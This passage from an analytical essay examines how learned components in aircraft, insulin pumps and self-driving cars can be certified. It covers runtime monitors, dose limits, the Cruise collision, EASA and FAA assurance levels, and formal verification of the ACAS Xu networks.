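To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which hosts results from the US Defense Department programme that funded the work, describes the platform as Boeing's Deep Taxi system. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the paper on the project, concludes that the design can maintain safety despite defects in the network.

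This is direct evidence for premise 4 of the argument from certification, since conventional monitors compensated for a faulty learned component. But the team had chosen the defects, and the demonstration produced no failure rate. The task also suited the method, because GPS can measure the hazard without a camera. Cofer listed as a potential problem that engineers may not be able to define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. The taxiing system needed three position estimates, a selector, a contingency manager and a check on the training data to supervise a network with one output.

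### Later tests with learned controllers

Several teams have since studied taxiing when the monitor has no independent measurement and must rely on the network's own estimate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the aircraft's distance from the centre line into five bands and its heading into three, giving 15 possible states. The network outputs a set of states calibrated to contain the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows only steering commands that are acceptable in every state in the set. If the set includes states on both sides of the line, the shield rules out sharp turns either way.

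*GUARDIAN* (2026) applied a safety filter to a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. Without the filter, an attacker could steer the aircraft off the runway with calculated changes to its sensor data. With the filter on, the range of possible positions still reached past the runway's edge for about three metres of travel. The filter responded with the hardest available right turn, which moved every possible position in a safe direction, and the aircraft stayed on the runway.

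Both methods need a good estimate of how wrong the network can be, which changes with conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore split images for TaxiNet, Boeing's 24-layer taxiing network, into bright and dark sets and estimated the errors separately for each. A shield calibrated on a mixture would be too lenient in whichever light the network handles worse. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann combine a similar statistical analysis with monitoring during operation, aimed at EASA's assurance objectives.

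DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that machine-learning agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights, including practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board were the fallback. They could switch the agents off but did not need to during the dogfights. Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the campaign. The campaign shows that a team can revise a learned controller quickly when a pilot can take over, but test pilots are an expensive fallback that few civil operators could copy.

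NASA has tested a fallback on small drones that doesn't depend on test pilots (Ancel et al 2024). A monitoring system ran independently of the autopilot, which had no formal assurance. It assessed the risk during flight and could start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or leave the decision to the remote pilot.

Engineers also have to check the monitors themselves. NASA writes monitors in a language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into the C code that runs on the aircraft. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that proves the C code equivalent to the original monitor. While testing it on Copilot's own examples, they found several compiler bugs, including unsafe use of memory. One bug made the function that returns a number's sign give 1 for zero instead of 0, so a monitor that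 used it to tell level flight from a climb could have mistaken level flight for a climb. Copilot's developers fixed the bugs. The tool took just under a year to build, which is encouraging for runtime assurance because it shows that a modest project can prove that small monitors are compiled correctly. But the bugs also show that a monitor with readable rules can still run incorrectly.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) drew up a structured safety argument for a neural-network flight controller behind a runtime filter, under the US military's airworthiness criteria. They included the filter because they consider such networks "difficult or impossible to certify" under those criteria.

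In June 2026 the FAA's research programme published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It assesses runtime assurance and contingency management as ways to reduce the risks of learned components, alongside methods for testing and verifying the models. It also recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, better methods for handling uncertainty in the models, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI, so it doesn't treat the existing methods as a complete answer. The new standards would be much less urgent if a monitor and fallback were enough to bring learned components under the existing rules.

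### Dose limits in insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which damages organs over years and can cause a dangerous build-up of acid within a day. Too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor under the skin every five minutes and adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers.

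The controller in most of these systems isn't learned. Control-IQ, sold by the pump maker Tandem, grew out of research at the University of Virginia and uses explicit equations to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre, it reduces the background flow of insulin, and below 70 it stops the flow. Above 180 it may give a correction dose, but only 60% of the calculated amount, at most once an hour and never more than 6 units. For a person whose glucose falls by 50 for each unit, a prediction of 210 is 100 above the target of 110. The full correction would be 2 units, so the pump gives 1.2. Control-IQ also caps the total over any two hours at half the person's usual daily insulin.

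That last cap does little by itself. Someone who uses 40 units a day could receive 20 units in two hours, which might be reasonable around a very large meal but could kill a person asleep. The protection comes mainly from the rules that depend on predicted glucose. An earlier University of Virginia design by Hughes, Patek and colleagues (2010) reduces the flow gradually instead of switching it off:

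actual flow = normal flow / (1 + k·R)

R measures the risk of low blood sugar. It is zero at a glucose of 112.5 and rises steeply below that, and k sets how cautious the system is for a particular person. With k at 0.5, the formula leaves about 54% of the normal flow at a glucose of 90, 20% at 70 and 10% at 54. The formula works like the safety filter on the car approaching a wall.

An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what is already in the body, and a dose keeps working for several hours. Once a person has too much active insulin, the pump can't correct it, and the person has to eat sugar. Whether the pump can keep glucose safe therefore depends on past doses as well as current glucose, so its limits must prevent an overdose.

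In a 2019 trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people to use either Control-IQ or a sensor with an ordinary pump for six months. Time in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. This is strong evidence that automatic control with firm limits is safe and useful, but the trial tested a controller whose equations engineers can read.

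The University of Virginia has also tested a neural network, which Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) trained to imitate another of its controllers. The original solves a demanding optimisation problem for each dose. Fifteen people spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with each controller, in random order. Their blood glucose was in the healthy range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and below it 2.0% and 1.8% of the time, respectively. Given identical inputs, the two controllers' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour. The network needed a sixth of the computing, so it could run on a simpler device.

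Those close results are better evidence about imitation than about learning from scratch. The researchers had an established controller to compare the network against, which the developers of a pedestrian detector don't have. A small average difference also doesn't rule out a large individual one, and one very large dose matters more than thousands of tiny deviations. Nobody had a serious adverse event, but the trial covered only 300 hours (15 people for 20 hours each). By the same formula as before, a rate of one serious event per 100 hours would still be consistent with that result. The trial wasn't designed to test a monitor around the network.

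### When an insulin system's sensor or battery fails

Dose limits protect against too much insulin, but not too little. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave readings that were too low over long periods. It had received 736 reports of serious injury and seven of deaths possibly connected to the problem, among all users, many of whom dose by hand. An automated system with such a sensor would cut the insulin of a person who needed it, even if every rule worked as designed. In runtime assurance terms, the fallback is safe for hours but not indefinitely, and someone must notice that the sensor is wrong within that time.

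In 2024, a fault in Tandem's iPhone app made the app crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries when the FDA announced the recall. The automatic dosing rules run on the pump, not the phone, but the app used up the power they needed. Sha's condition that faults in the complex software mustn't disable the supervisor therefore covers power as well as memory and processor time.

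### What carmakers say about their onboard checks

Carmakers have put learned driving software into production with checks around it, but most public information about those checks comes from the companies themselves.

Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its driving software would appear first in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Nvidia says an end-to-end neural network does most of the driving, while classical software runs in parallel to add redundancy and safety limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in the launch speech that a safety evaluator checks whether the learned model can handle the situation with high confidence, and otherwise passes control to the classical software. He said the classical software is fully traceable and took Nvidia at least five years to build. Mercedes-Benz offers the system as driver assistance, so a human still has to supervise it.

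This resembles Simplex, but Nvidia didn't say whether the evaluator relies on the network's own confidence. If it does, the design breaks Wan and colleagues' condition that a network must not be able to loosen its own check. The fallback also has to drive the car in traffic, so it must recognise vehicles and pedestrians. Such a program takes years to build and, however traceable, is much longer than the few lines of the braking rule. The companies have published no figures on how often the classical software takes over or how well it then drives.

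Waymo's cars have no human driver to back them up. In December 2025, the company described a large learned model that interprets sensor data and generates possible paths for the car, and a separate onboard validation layer that checks those paths. The model also produces explicit descriptions of road users and the road, so the check doesn't have to rely on raw images alone. Waymo doesn't explain which rules the layer applies, whether it contains learned parts, or what happens to a path that fails. Its cars have a much better crash record than human drivers, but the record doesn't show how much of that is due to the check rather than to a good learned driver, several kinds of sensor and cautious choices about where to operate.

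In an earlier Waymo failure, in December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software mispredicted where the pickup would go. Waymo recalled the software on 444 cars. A check on the planned path would have prevented the collisions only if it didn't use the same prediction. The second collision shows a drawback of repeatability, since every car in the fleet had the same software error.

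### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Their report, published in January 2024, gives the following sequence of events.

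1. A human driver in the lane beside the Cruise car hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path.
2. The Cruise car braked but had almost no time, and hit the pedestrian at about 19 miles per hour.
3. The software registered a collision. But its estimate of where the pedestrian was had become inaccurate, so it classified a frontal impact as one on the side of the car.
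4. The car stopped. For a frontal impact the programmed response was to stay where it was, but for a side impact it was to pull over out of traffic.
5. The car moved off again with the pedestrian underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached more than 7 miles per hour.
6. It stopped before finishing the manoeuvre, after its diagnostics detected an abnormal wheel speed that the pedestrian's body had caused.

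A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but didn't classify or track them. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the first impact either, but that an attentive one would have known something had happened and wouldn't have driven on without checking. In a later analysis, Koopman faulted the car for not reacting to the crash in the next lane before the pedestrian landed in front of it.

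The pull-over rule was sensible. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco's fire department had complained about robotaxis getting in its way. The rule also did not malfunction, and after a side impact with nobody under the car, it would have done what its designers wanted. Anyone could have read the rule and traced it to a requirement. A proof that the code implemented it correctly would have been valid but would not have helped, because the mistake was in the information the rule received.

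The normal driving and the choice of fallback both relied on the same tracking of the pedestrian, so one error defeated both. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, this falls under the shared term C, and more reliable pull-over code would not have reduced C. The car finally stopped because of a wheel speed reading, which the software misclassified as a mechanical fault. That reading came from a simple sensor with no connection to the cameras, an independence the collision check had lacked.

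Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after such collisions. The new rule is better because it relies less on perception: the car no longer has to be certain whether the impact was frontal or from the side. Staying in the lane is usually tolerable after a side impact and may save a life after a frontal one. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar response with a risk of serious injury could have occurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles, so ordinary testing would probably not have found the fault.

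### How much of this record concerns learned components

| Case | Supervised part | Learned? | What the system monitors | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 Auto GCAS | Pilot | No | Predicted recovery path against a terrain map | Roll level and pull up | 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved |
| Taxiing experiment | Centre-line network | Yes | Position from GPS, vision and inertial sensors | Slow down or stop | Safe despite two deliberate training defects |
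| X-62A | Dogfighting agents | Yes | The aircraft's behaviour, watched by pilots | Safety pilots | No takeover during the dogfights |
| Control-IQ | Dosing equations | No | Predicted glucose | Reduce or stop insulin | Ten percentage points more time in the healthy range |
| Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz | Driving network | Yes | Whether the network can handle the situation | Classical driving software | No published figures |
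| Waymo | Learned driver | Yes | Planned paths | Not described | Crash figures for the whole car only |
| Cruise | Automated driver with learned perception | Partly | Type of collision | Stay put or pull over | Dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet |

Of the two systems with long records in service, Auto GCAS supervises a pilot and Control-IQ supervises a set of equations. Their success carries over to a neural network in one respect, because a monitor that checks only where the aircraft is heading works the same way whoever or whatever is steering. But a network may need the monitor to act more often than a pilot does, since pilots rarely need rescuing from the ground. If a network needed it once every ten flight hours, and the recovery failed once in 560 attempts, the limit that the F-16 tests support, the aircraft would hit the ground about once in 5,600 hours. Aviation allows a catastrophic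 failure once in a billion hours. The manufacturer therefore still needs evidence about the network, because a fallback that is good enough for a good pilot can be inadequate for a mediocre network.

The taxiing experiment comes closest to what premise 4 claims, and it succeeded with instruments that were independent of the network under test. Auto GCAS similarly has a terrain map and a navigation system. A robotaxi has no map of where pedestrians are. Until robotaxi makers publish how their checks perform when the main perception system is wrong, the Cruise collision is the most detailed public evidence of what can happen.

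## Certifying learned components by restricting them

Under runtime assurance, a network can be allowed to do a dangerous job because other software can overrule it. A manufacturer can instead give the network a safer or simpler job for which the available evidence is enough. Six restrictions are common, and most projects combine several of them.

| Restriction | What it makes easier | What the manufacturer gives up |
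|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Every aircraft flies the version that the testers examined | Adaptation in service |
| Supervised learning only | Every training example comes with a correct answer that reviewers can check | Controllers that learn by trial and error |
| Advisory role | A person can reject a bad output | Automation of the task itself |
| Low assurance level | The standard asks for less evidence | Any function whose failure could be serious |
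| Narrow operational design domain | The data and tests have fewer conditions to cover | Use in all other conditions |
| Small network | A computer can prove properties for whole ranges of inputs | Tasks that need large networks, such as recognising objects in images |

Narrowing the domain can save a lot of work. The data for the fuel network had to cover 6,480 combinations of pitch, roll, temperature and fuel quantity. If the manufacturer uses the network in only two of the six pitch bands, 2,160 combinations remain, and the old program can handle the steeper angles. This works because the aircraft measures its pitch and can switch programs at the boundary. No instrument measures whether the shadows on a runway are unusual, so a manufacturer can't exclude them in the same way.

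A low assurance level helps certification even more. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) checked a machine-learning workflow against DO-178C's objectives for level D and found that it can satisfy them, despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and ordinary software development. Level D doesn't require traceability to the code, so developers don't have to explain the weights. Premise 2, that learned models can't supply the evidence certification demands, is therefore false at level D even under the existing standard.

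### The Collins cruise-level function

An airliner's most economical altitude changes during a flight, partly because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude to the pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do it instead. According to Evans, Kyle Ford of Collins told the 2025 business aviation convention that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the company's goal was to test the certification path.

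The function is level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the company chose it for that reason. Collins and the FAA could then work out what evidence a network needs without exposing anyone to much risk. Collins submitted a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it should operate
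- the data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure
- test results for accuracy and reliability against the function's requirements

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper that applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network even though it was a small part of a larger piece of software.

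The Collins case shows that a regulator will agree to a way of approving a trained network based on evidence about its data, training and performance. But the issue paper doesn't itself approve the equipment, and the risk was about as low as it can be for a function that needs any assurance.

Collins had another advantage over most developers of learned components, because an existing algorithm could in principle calculate the right answer for any input. If the algorithm took one second per answer, a hundred processors could produce ten million correct answers in a little over a day. If the network matched all of them, its error rate on inputs of that kind would be below 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. Developers of a network that recognises runways in photographs could not correctly label ten million images in that time.

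### The ceiling at level C

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications in which the learned part contains no level A or B items and the developers used offline supervised learning. It has also ruled out lowering a learned component's level simply because the component is part of a larger system.

This second rule could prevent European manufacturers from using runtime assurance to get a learned component under the ceiling. If it covers the pairing of a level C controller with a level A monitor, a monitored network in a level A function would itself count as level A, and the agency wouldn't accept it. The word "simply", which is Bezzecchi and colleagues' wording, leaves room for a manufacturer with an independent monitor to argue that its case is different.

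The joint standard that SAE and EUROCAE are writing, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, has a similar limit. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue covers only models that were trained by supervised learning, don't adapt in service, and need level C or lower. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, the manufacturer can't use the standard. The standard follows the logic of learning assurance and scales its objectives to the severity of a failure. It leaves out information security and human factors, although the committee has set up groups to work on both.

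The committee had planned to publish the standard in June 2026. Its first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and it planned a second for March 2026. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by the end of June 2027. Until the standard appears, companies have to keep agreeing on the evidence for each project, as Collins did.

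*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper would lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant shows that its AI makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case. The reduction wouldn't be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and it couldn't take the level below a fixed minimum. EASA didn't mention the reduction in its announcement of the draft, and it may still change the proposal in response to the consultation.

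The exception could matter most at level B. Suppose a system that warns pilots about gliders is level B because a misleading warning could be hazardous, but flight data show that it would prevent many more collisions than it caused. The reduction would make it level C, and EASA could accept it if the ceiling did not change. A level A function would not benefit. The exception brings aviation a little closer to the FDA's practice of weighing benefit against risk, but only for failures short of catastrophe.

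The American manufacturers' association, AIA, argues that a learned component shouldn't have to meet higher safety requirements than a conventional one with the same risk, and that authorities should judge it by its role in the system. A ceiling that applies only to learned components conflicts with that principle. But equal requirements wouldn't help much at levels A and B if they meant meeting DO-178C's existing objectives, because developers can't write low-level requirements for a network's weights. Manufacturers would gain only if authorities accepted a different kind of evidence as equally strong, which EASA isn't yet ready to do.

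### Daedalean's attempt at level C

The Swiss company Daedalean has tried to get a learned function approved above level D. Its system uses cameras to look for other aircraft and warns the pilot, who still decides what to do. AOPA, the American pilots' association, describes PilotEye, the version for aeroplanes, as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems and says it can also spot birds, gliders and parachutes.

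Daedalean's schedule slipped repeatedly. The company planned in its roadmap to get level C approval for traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023, and to upgrade to level B in 2024, when the system would fly emergency landings itself. By June 2025 the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits of the traffic detector, and the company expected approval by the end of the year, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA to first approve a learned system that warns of runway overruns, and then traffic detection.

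In January 2026 the defence company Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. The press release describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" but names no approval, and Destinus plans to use the technology mostly in missiles, interceptors and military drones. No authority appears to have announced an approval of the traffic detector since. The Collins agreement at level D therefore seems to be as far as any learned avionics function has got with a regulator, apart from research such as the FAA's level A study with GE.

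The delays show that level C is much harder to reach than level D, even for a system that only advises. They don't show that the detector failed its audits, because the regulators were still working out their requirements during those years.

### How a computer proves something about a network

The last restriction in the table, keeping the network small, allows formal verification, which proves what the network does on every input in a range.

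Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron does a small calculation and replaces a negative result with zero:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)  
b = max(0, 1 − 2x)  
output = a + b

Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron is either on, when its calculation gives a positive number, or off. That leaves four cases:

- If only a is on, the output is 2x − 1, which is at most 1.
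- If only b is on, the output is 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.
- If both are off, the output is 0.
- Both can't be on, because x would have to be above and below 0.5 at the same time.

The requirement therefore holds for every x, including values nobody will test. But the number of cases doubles with each neuron. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one.

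Bounding the neurons separately is much faster. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, so the output can't exceed 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the requirement. If the computer splits the range at 0.5, one neuron is always off in each half, so the bound drops to 1 and the proof succeeds. Many modern tools likewise split the problem only where the quick bounds are too loose.

### The ACAS Xu networks

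The best-known test of formal verification concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft and part of a family intended to replace the equipment airliners carry today. The designers calculated the best advice in advance for a huge number of encounters between two aircraft and stored the results in tables, which take up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

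Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network had five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six layers of 50 neurons. It scored five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, then at Stanford University, checked these networks with a tool called Reluplex. The tool represents a network as a set of equations and searches for an input that breaks a stated property. Showing that no such input exists proves the property. To save time, the tool postpones deciding whether each neuron is on or off, and for most neurons it never has to decide.

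The researchers wrote ten properties. One was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved most of the properties tested on most of the networks, though some proofs took more than a day and other attempts ran out of time. It also found violations. One property covered cases where the other aircraft was at a very different altitude and the system had already advised a weak left turn. The network was supposed to continue that advice or report "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither.

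Marabou, a later tool from the same line of work, gave similarly mixed results on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. According to Cofer (2023), it confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, a serious fault that tests might have missed.

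Formal verification scales badly. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, because the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Some kinds of proof are possible for larger networks. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has used an image classifier with 138 million parameters since 2022, and tools have proved some properties of it. But those proofs concern small changes to individual photographs, while the ACAS Xu proofs cover whole classes of encounter. A comparison of tools for collision avoidance, which Christensen and colleagues cite, found none that could settle every question and also run fast enough on large problems.

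Image networks have a second problem that faster tools won't solve. Engineers could write "directly ahead and approaching" as limits on a distance, two angles and two speeds, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as limits on pixel brightness, so there is no formula for a tool to check. Local robustness is therefore the main property that a tool can prove about a pedestrian detector.

### A table for the network's mistakes

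Ten properties don't describe everything that a collision-avoidance system should do, and a network can satisfy all ten and still give worse advice than the table. In 2021 Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that agrees with the table throughout the range they checked. Christensen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The engineers divide the possible encounters into boxes, each covering a small range of positions and headings.
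2. For each box, a fast tool bounds the network's outputs and checks whether its advice always agrees with the table's. Slower tools, including Reluplex, examine the boxes that the fast one can't decide.
3. If the tools can't confirm agreement in a box, the engineers store the table's advice for it in a small extract, the "safety net".
4. In flight, the program first looks for the current encounter in the extract. If it finds it, it uses the stored advice, and otherwise it asks the network.

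Damour and colleagues limited the check to one moment in the encounter and one pair of speeds, which still left 304,000 boxes. In one of the two best designs, the networks took up 122 megabytes and the extract 162 kilobytes. In the other, the networks took up 218 megabytes and the extract 39 kilobytes. The networks alone agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and the extract corrected the rest.

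The argument for certification is that the table is the specification, so a system that agrees with it everywhere meets every requirement. The quality of the network affects only the size of the system, because a worse network needs a bigger extract. Engineers have to rule out mistakes in the original table separately, because the system would reproduce them.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built open-source versions for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. Networks with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons gave the best results of the many designs they tried, reproducing at least 97% of the table. The complete system for turns was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table, and the one for climbs and descents was more than ten times smaller, so both fit in the memory of existing avionics.

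Christensen and colleagues' guarantee is narrower in that it covers only the points on a grid, whereas Damour and colleagues proved agreement for every point inside a box. A real encounter will almost always fall between grid points, so the guarantee holds in flight only if the system first rounds each measurement to a grid point and the advice at that point also suits the true position. The full collision-avoidance systems also have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified ones, and the researchers haven't yet shown that the method works at that size.

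Even with such a guarantee, EASA's ceiling would apply to the hybrid, because the rule that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote makes no exception for a network that engineers have checked against its full specification. If regulators want to raise the ceiling in stages, such a network would be a better candidate than a camera system, since the evidence for it doesn't depend on a sample of conditions.

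### What the restrictions cost

The Collins network replaced an algorithm, the ACAS Xu networks replaced a table, and the insulin network in the University of Virginia's trial imitated an existing controller. In each case engineers already had a way to get the right answer, and the network reduced the computation or storage needed. These networks are the easiest to certify because their developers can check them against the original, but manufacturers also need them least.

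Machine learning helps most with functions that nobody can specify by hand. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation told the 2025 convention that only three functions in the company's automated flying system use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Joby uses classical methods for everything else. All three interpret the aircraft's surroundings, and a mistake in any of them could cause a crash if no pilot notices it.

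The assurance level of a perception network therefore depends largely on whether anyone else can catch its mistakes. Daedalean planned to certify its landing guidance at level C as an assistant to the pilot and at level B once it controlled the aircraft. The network's task would be much the same in both versions, but in the second its mistakes could reach the controls without passing through the pilot. For an airliner with no pilot, an undetected obstacle on the runway could be a catastrophic failure condition, which means level A. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes commercial aviation as still at the stage of decision support, and the present restrictions will keep the functions that most need machine learning at that stage.

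Restricted products can still be useful. A level C detector with no authority over the controls may save lives by pointing out a glider the pilot hasn't seen. The restrictions are mainly a problem for companies that want to remove the pilot.

### How far experience can raise the limits

The FAA and EASA expect to relax the restrictions as experience grows. The FAA sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as ways to gain that experience early. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's latest draft would let manufacturers collect evidence in "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data before anyone relies on it.

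The formula for failure-free testing gives a rough idea of how far this can go, if the FAA's limits on failure conditions are used to judge networks too. A major failure condition, which corresponds to level C, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a network does better than that, a manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours without such a failure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would log that many in a year. Level B requires 30 million hours, or ten years for a thousand aircraft. Level A would take the same thousand aircraft a thousand years, which is impractical for other complex components too.

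Service experience could therefore support level C on its own and might contribute a good deal at level B. At level A, manufacturers would need a proof, a monitor or evidence of a kind that doesn't yet exist. Because each retraining restarts the count of service hours, a company that improves its network every few months may never accumulate enough on one version. Durand thinks there is a "sweet spot" between frozen models and those that keep learning, but says regulators and industry still have to define how updates would work. Medical regulators already allow something similar through change control plans.

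Experience in a restricted role is also more useful for some networks than for others. An obstacle detector sees much the same images whether it advises a pilot or steers the aircraft, so its record as an adviser is good evidence of how it would perform in control. A network that flies the aircraft partly determines the situations it encounters. While it only advises, the pilot keeps the aircraft in ordinary conditions, and the record will contain few of the unusual situations that the network's own mistakes would cause.

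## Whether the certifiable part has to be symbolic

Premise 3 of the argument from certification is that symbolic components can supply the evidence that learned ones can't. The braking rule supports it, since a reviewer can check every case in an afternoon. But engineers could have either calculated the rule's 1.5-second threshold from braking distances or fitted it to recordings of thousands of near-collisions, in which case the number came from training. The reviewer would ask for different documents to support the number, but would check the rule itself the same way, because in both cases it makes one comparison and its output changes at one known point.

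A boiler's relief valve contains no rules, but an inspector can confirm on a test bench that its spring gives way at a set pressure. The valve and both versions of the braking rule are easy to approve because they are simple, somebody has fully specified what they should do, and they don't depend on the thing they guard against. Most parts with those properties are symbolic, since a simple, fully specified behaviour can usually be written as a few lines of code, but plenty of symbolic software lacks them.

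### Size against type

| | Simple or small | Complex or large |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic** | The braking rule. A reviewer can work through every case. | A reasoning engine that applies thousands of traffic rules. A reviewer can read each rule but can't list all the conclusions. |
| **Learned** | The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with 300 neurons each. Tools proved most of the properties they tested. | A network that turns camera images into driving commands. The evidence is mostly tests and statistics. |

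The argument from certification usually compares the braking rule with the driving network, which differ in both size and type. Looking at small networks and large rule bases separates these factors. A tool could settle many properties of the small networks for every input in a range, while few people could offer such evidence for a large rule base.

Companies are developing reasoning engines of this kind for cars. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* describes a project by Ignite, a venture of the car-parts maker Forvia Hella, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung company. Their software uses a knowledge graph as the car's rulebook and memory. It records what the car does, compares this with traffic rules, and is meant to let engineers and regulators trace the logic of each decision. So far it runs in simulation, and the claims come from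 the vendors.

Suppose such a rulebook contains the earlier statements that children may be near a stopped school bus and that a car must slow down wherever children may be nearby. Another engineer later adds that a parked school bus counts as stopped, so that the car also recognises buses in lay-bys. Each statement is reasonable, but the car will now slow down beside every school bus depot, even at midnight. Nobody wrote a rule for this, and a reviewer who approved the statements one at a time wouldn't have seen it.

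Exceptions cause similar trouble. British drivers may not normally cross a solid white line in the middle of the road, but they may do so to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 miles per hour or less if the road ahead is clear. A rulebook without this exception would leave the car stuck behind the cyclist, but applying the exception requires an estimate of the cyclist's speed, which probably comes from a neural network. A rulebook of 2,000 rules has about two million pairs that might interact in this way, not counting interactions among three or more rules.

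The reasoning engine is deterministic and can list the statements behind any conclusion, so it meets the wording of premise 1 better than a neural network does. But it produces the list after it has drawn the conclusion. It is still hard to predict what the engine will conclude in situations that nobody has tried, and such prediction was the most important requirement for frozen networks.

### How EASA treats symbolic AI

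EASA includes reasoning engines among the technologies that need new rules. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 slide presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists logic- and knowledge-based AI within the "technological scope of AI requiring guidance". This category solves problems by "drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base" and covers expert systems, inference engines, and search and optimisation methods. The list also includes hybrid AI, which mixes approaches, with neurosymbolic reasoning and large language models as its two examples. Neurosymbolic researchers recommend their design to regulators as the remedy for uncertifiable AI, but EASA still has to work out how to approve it.

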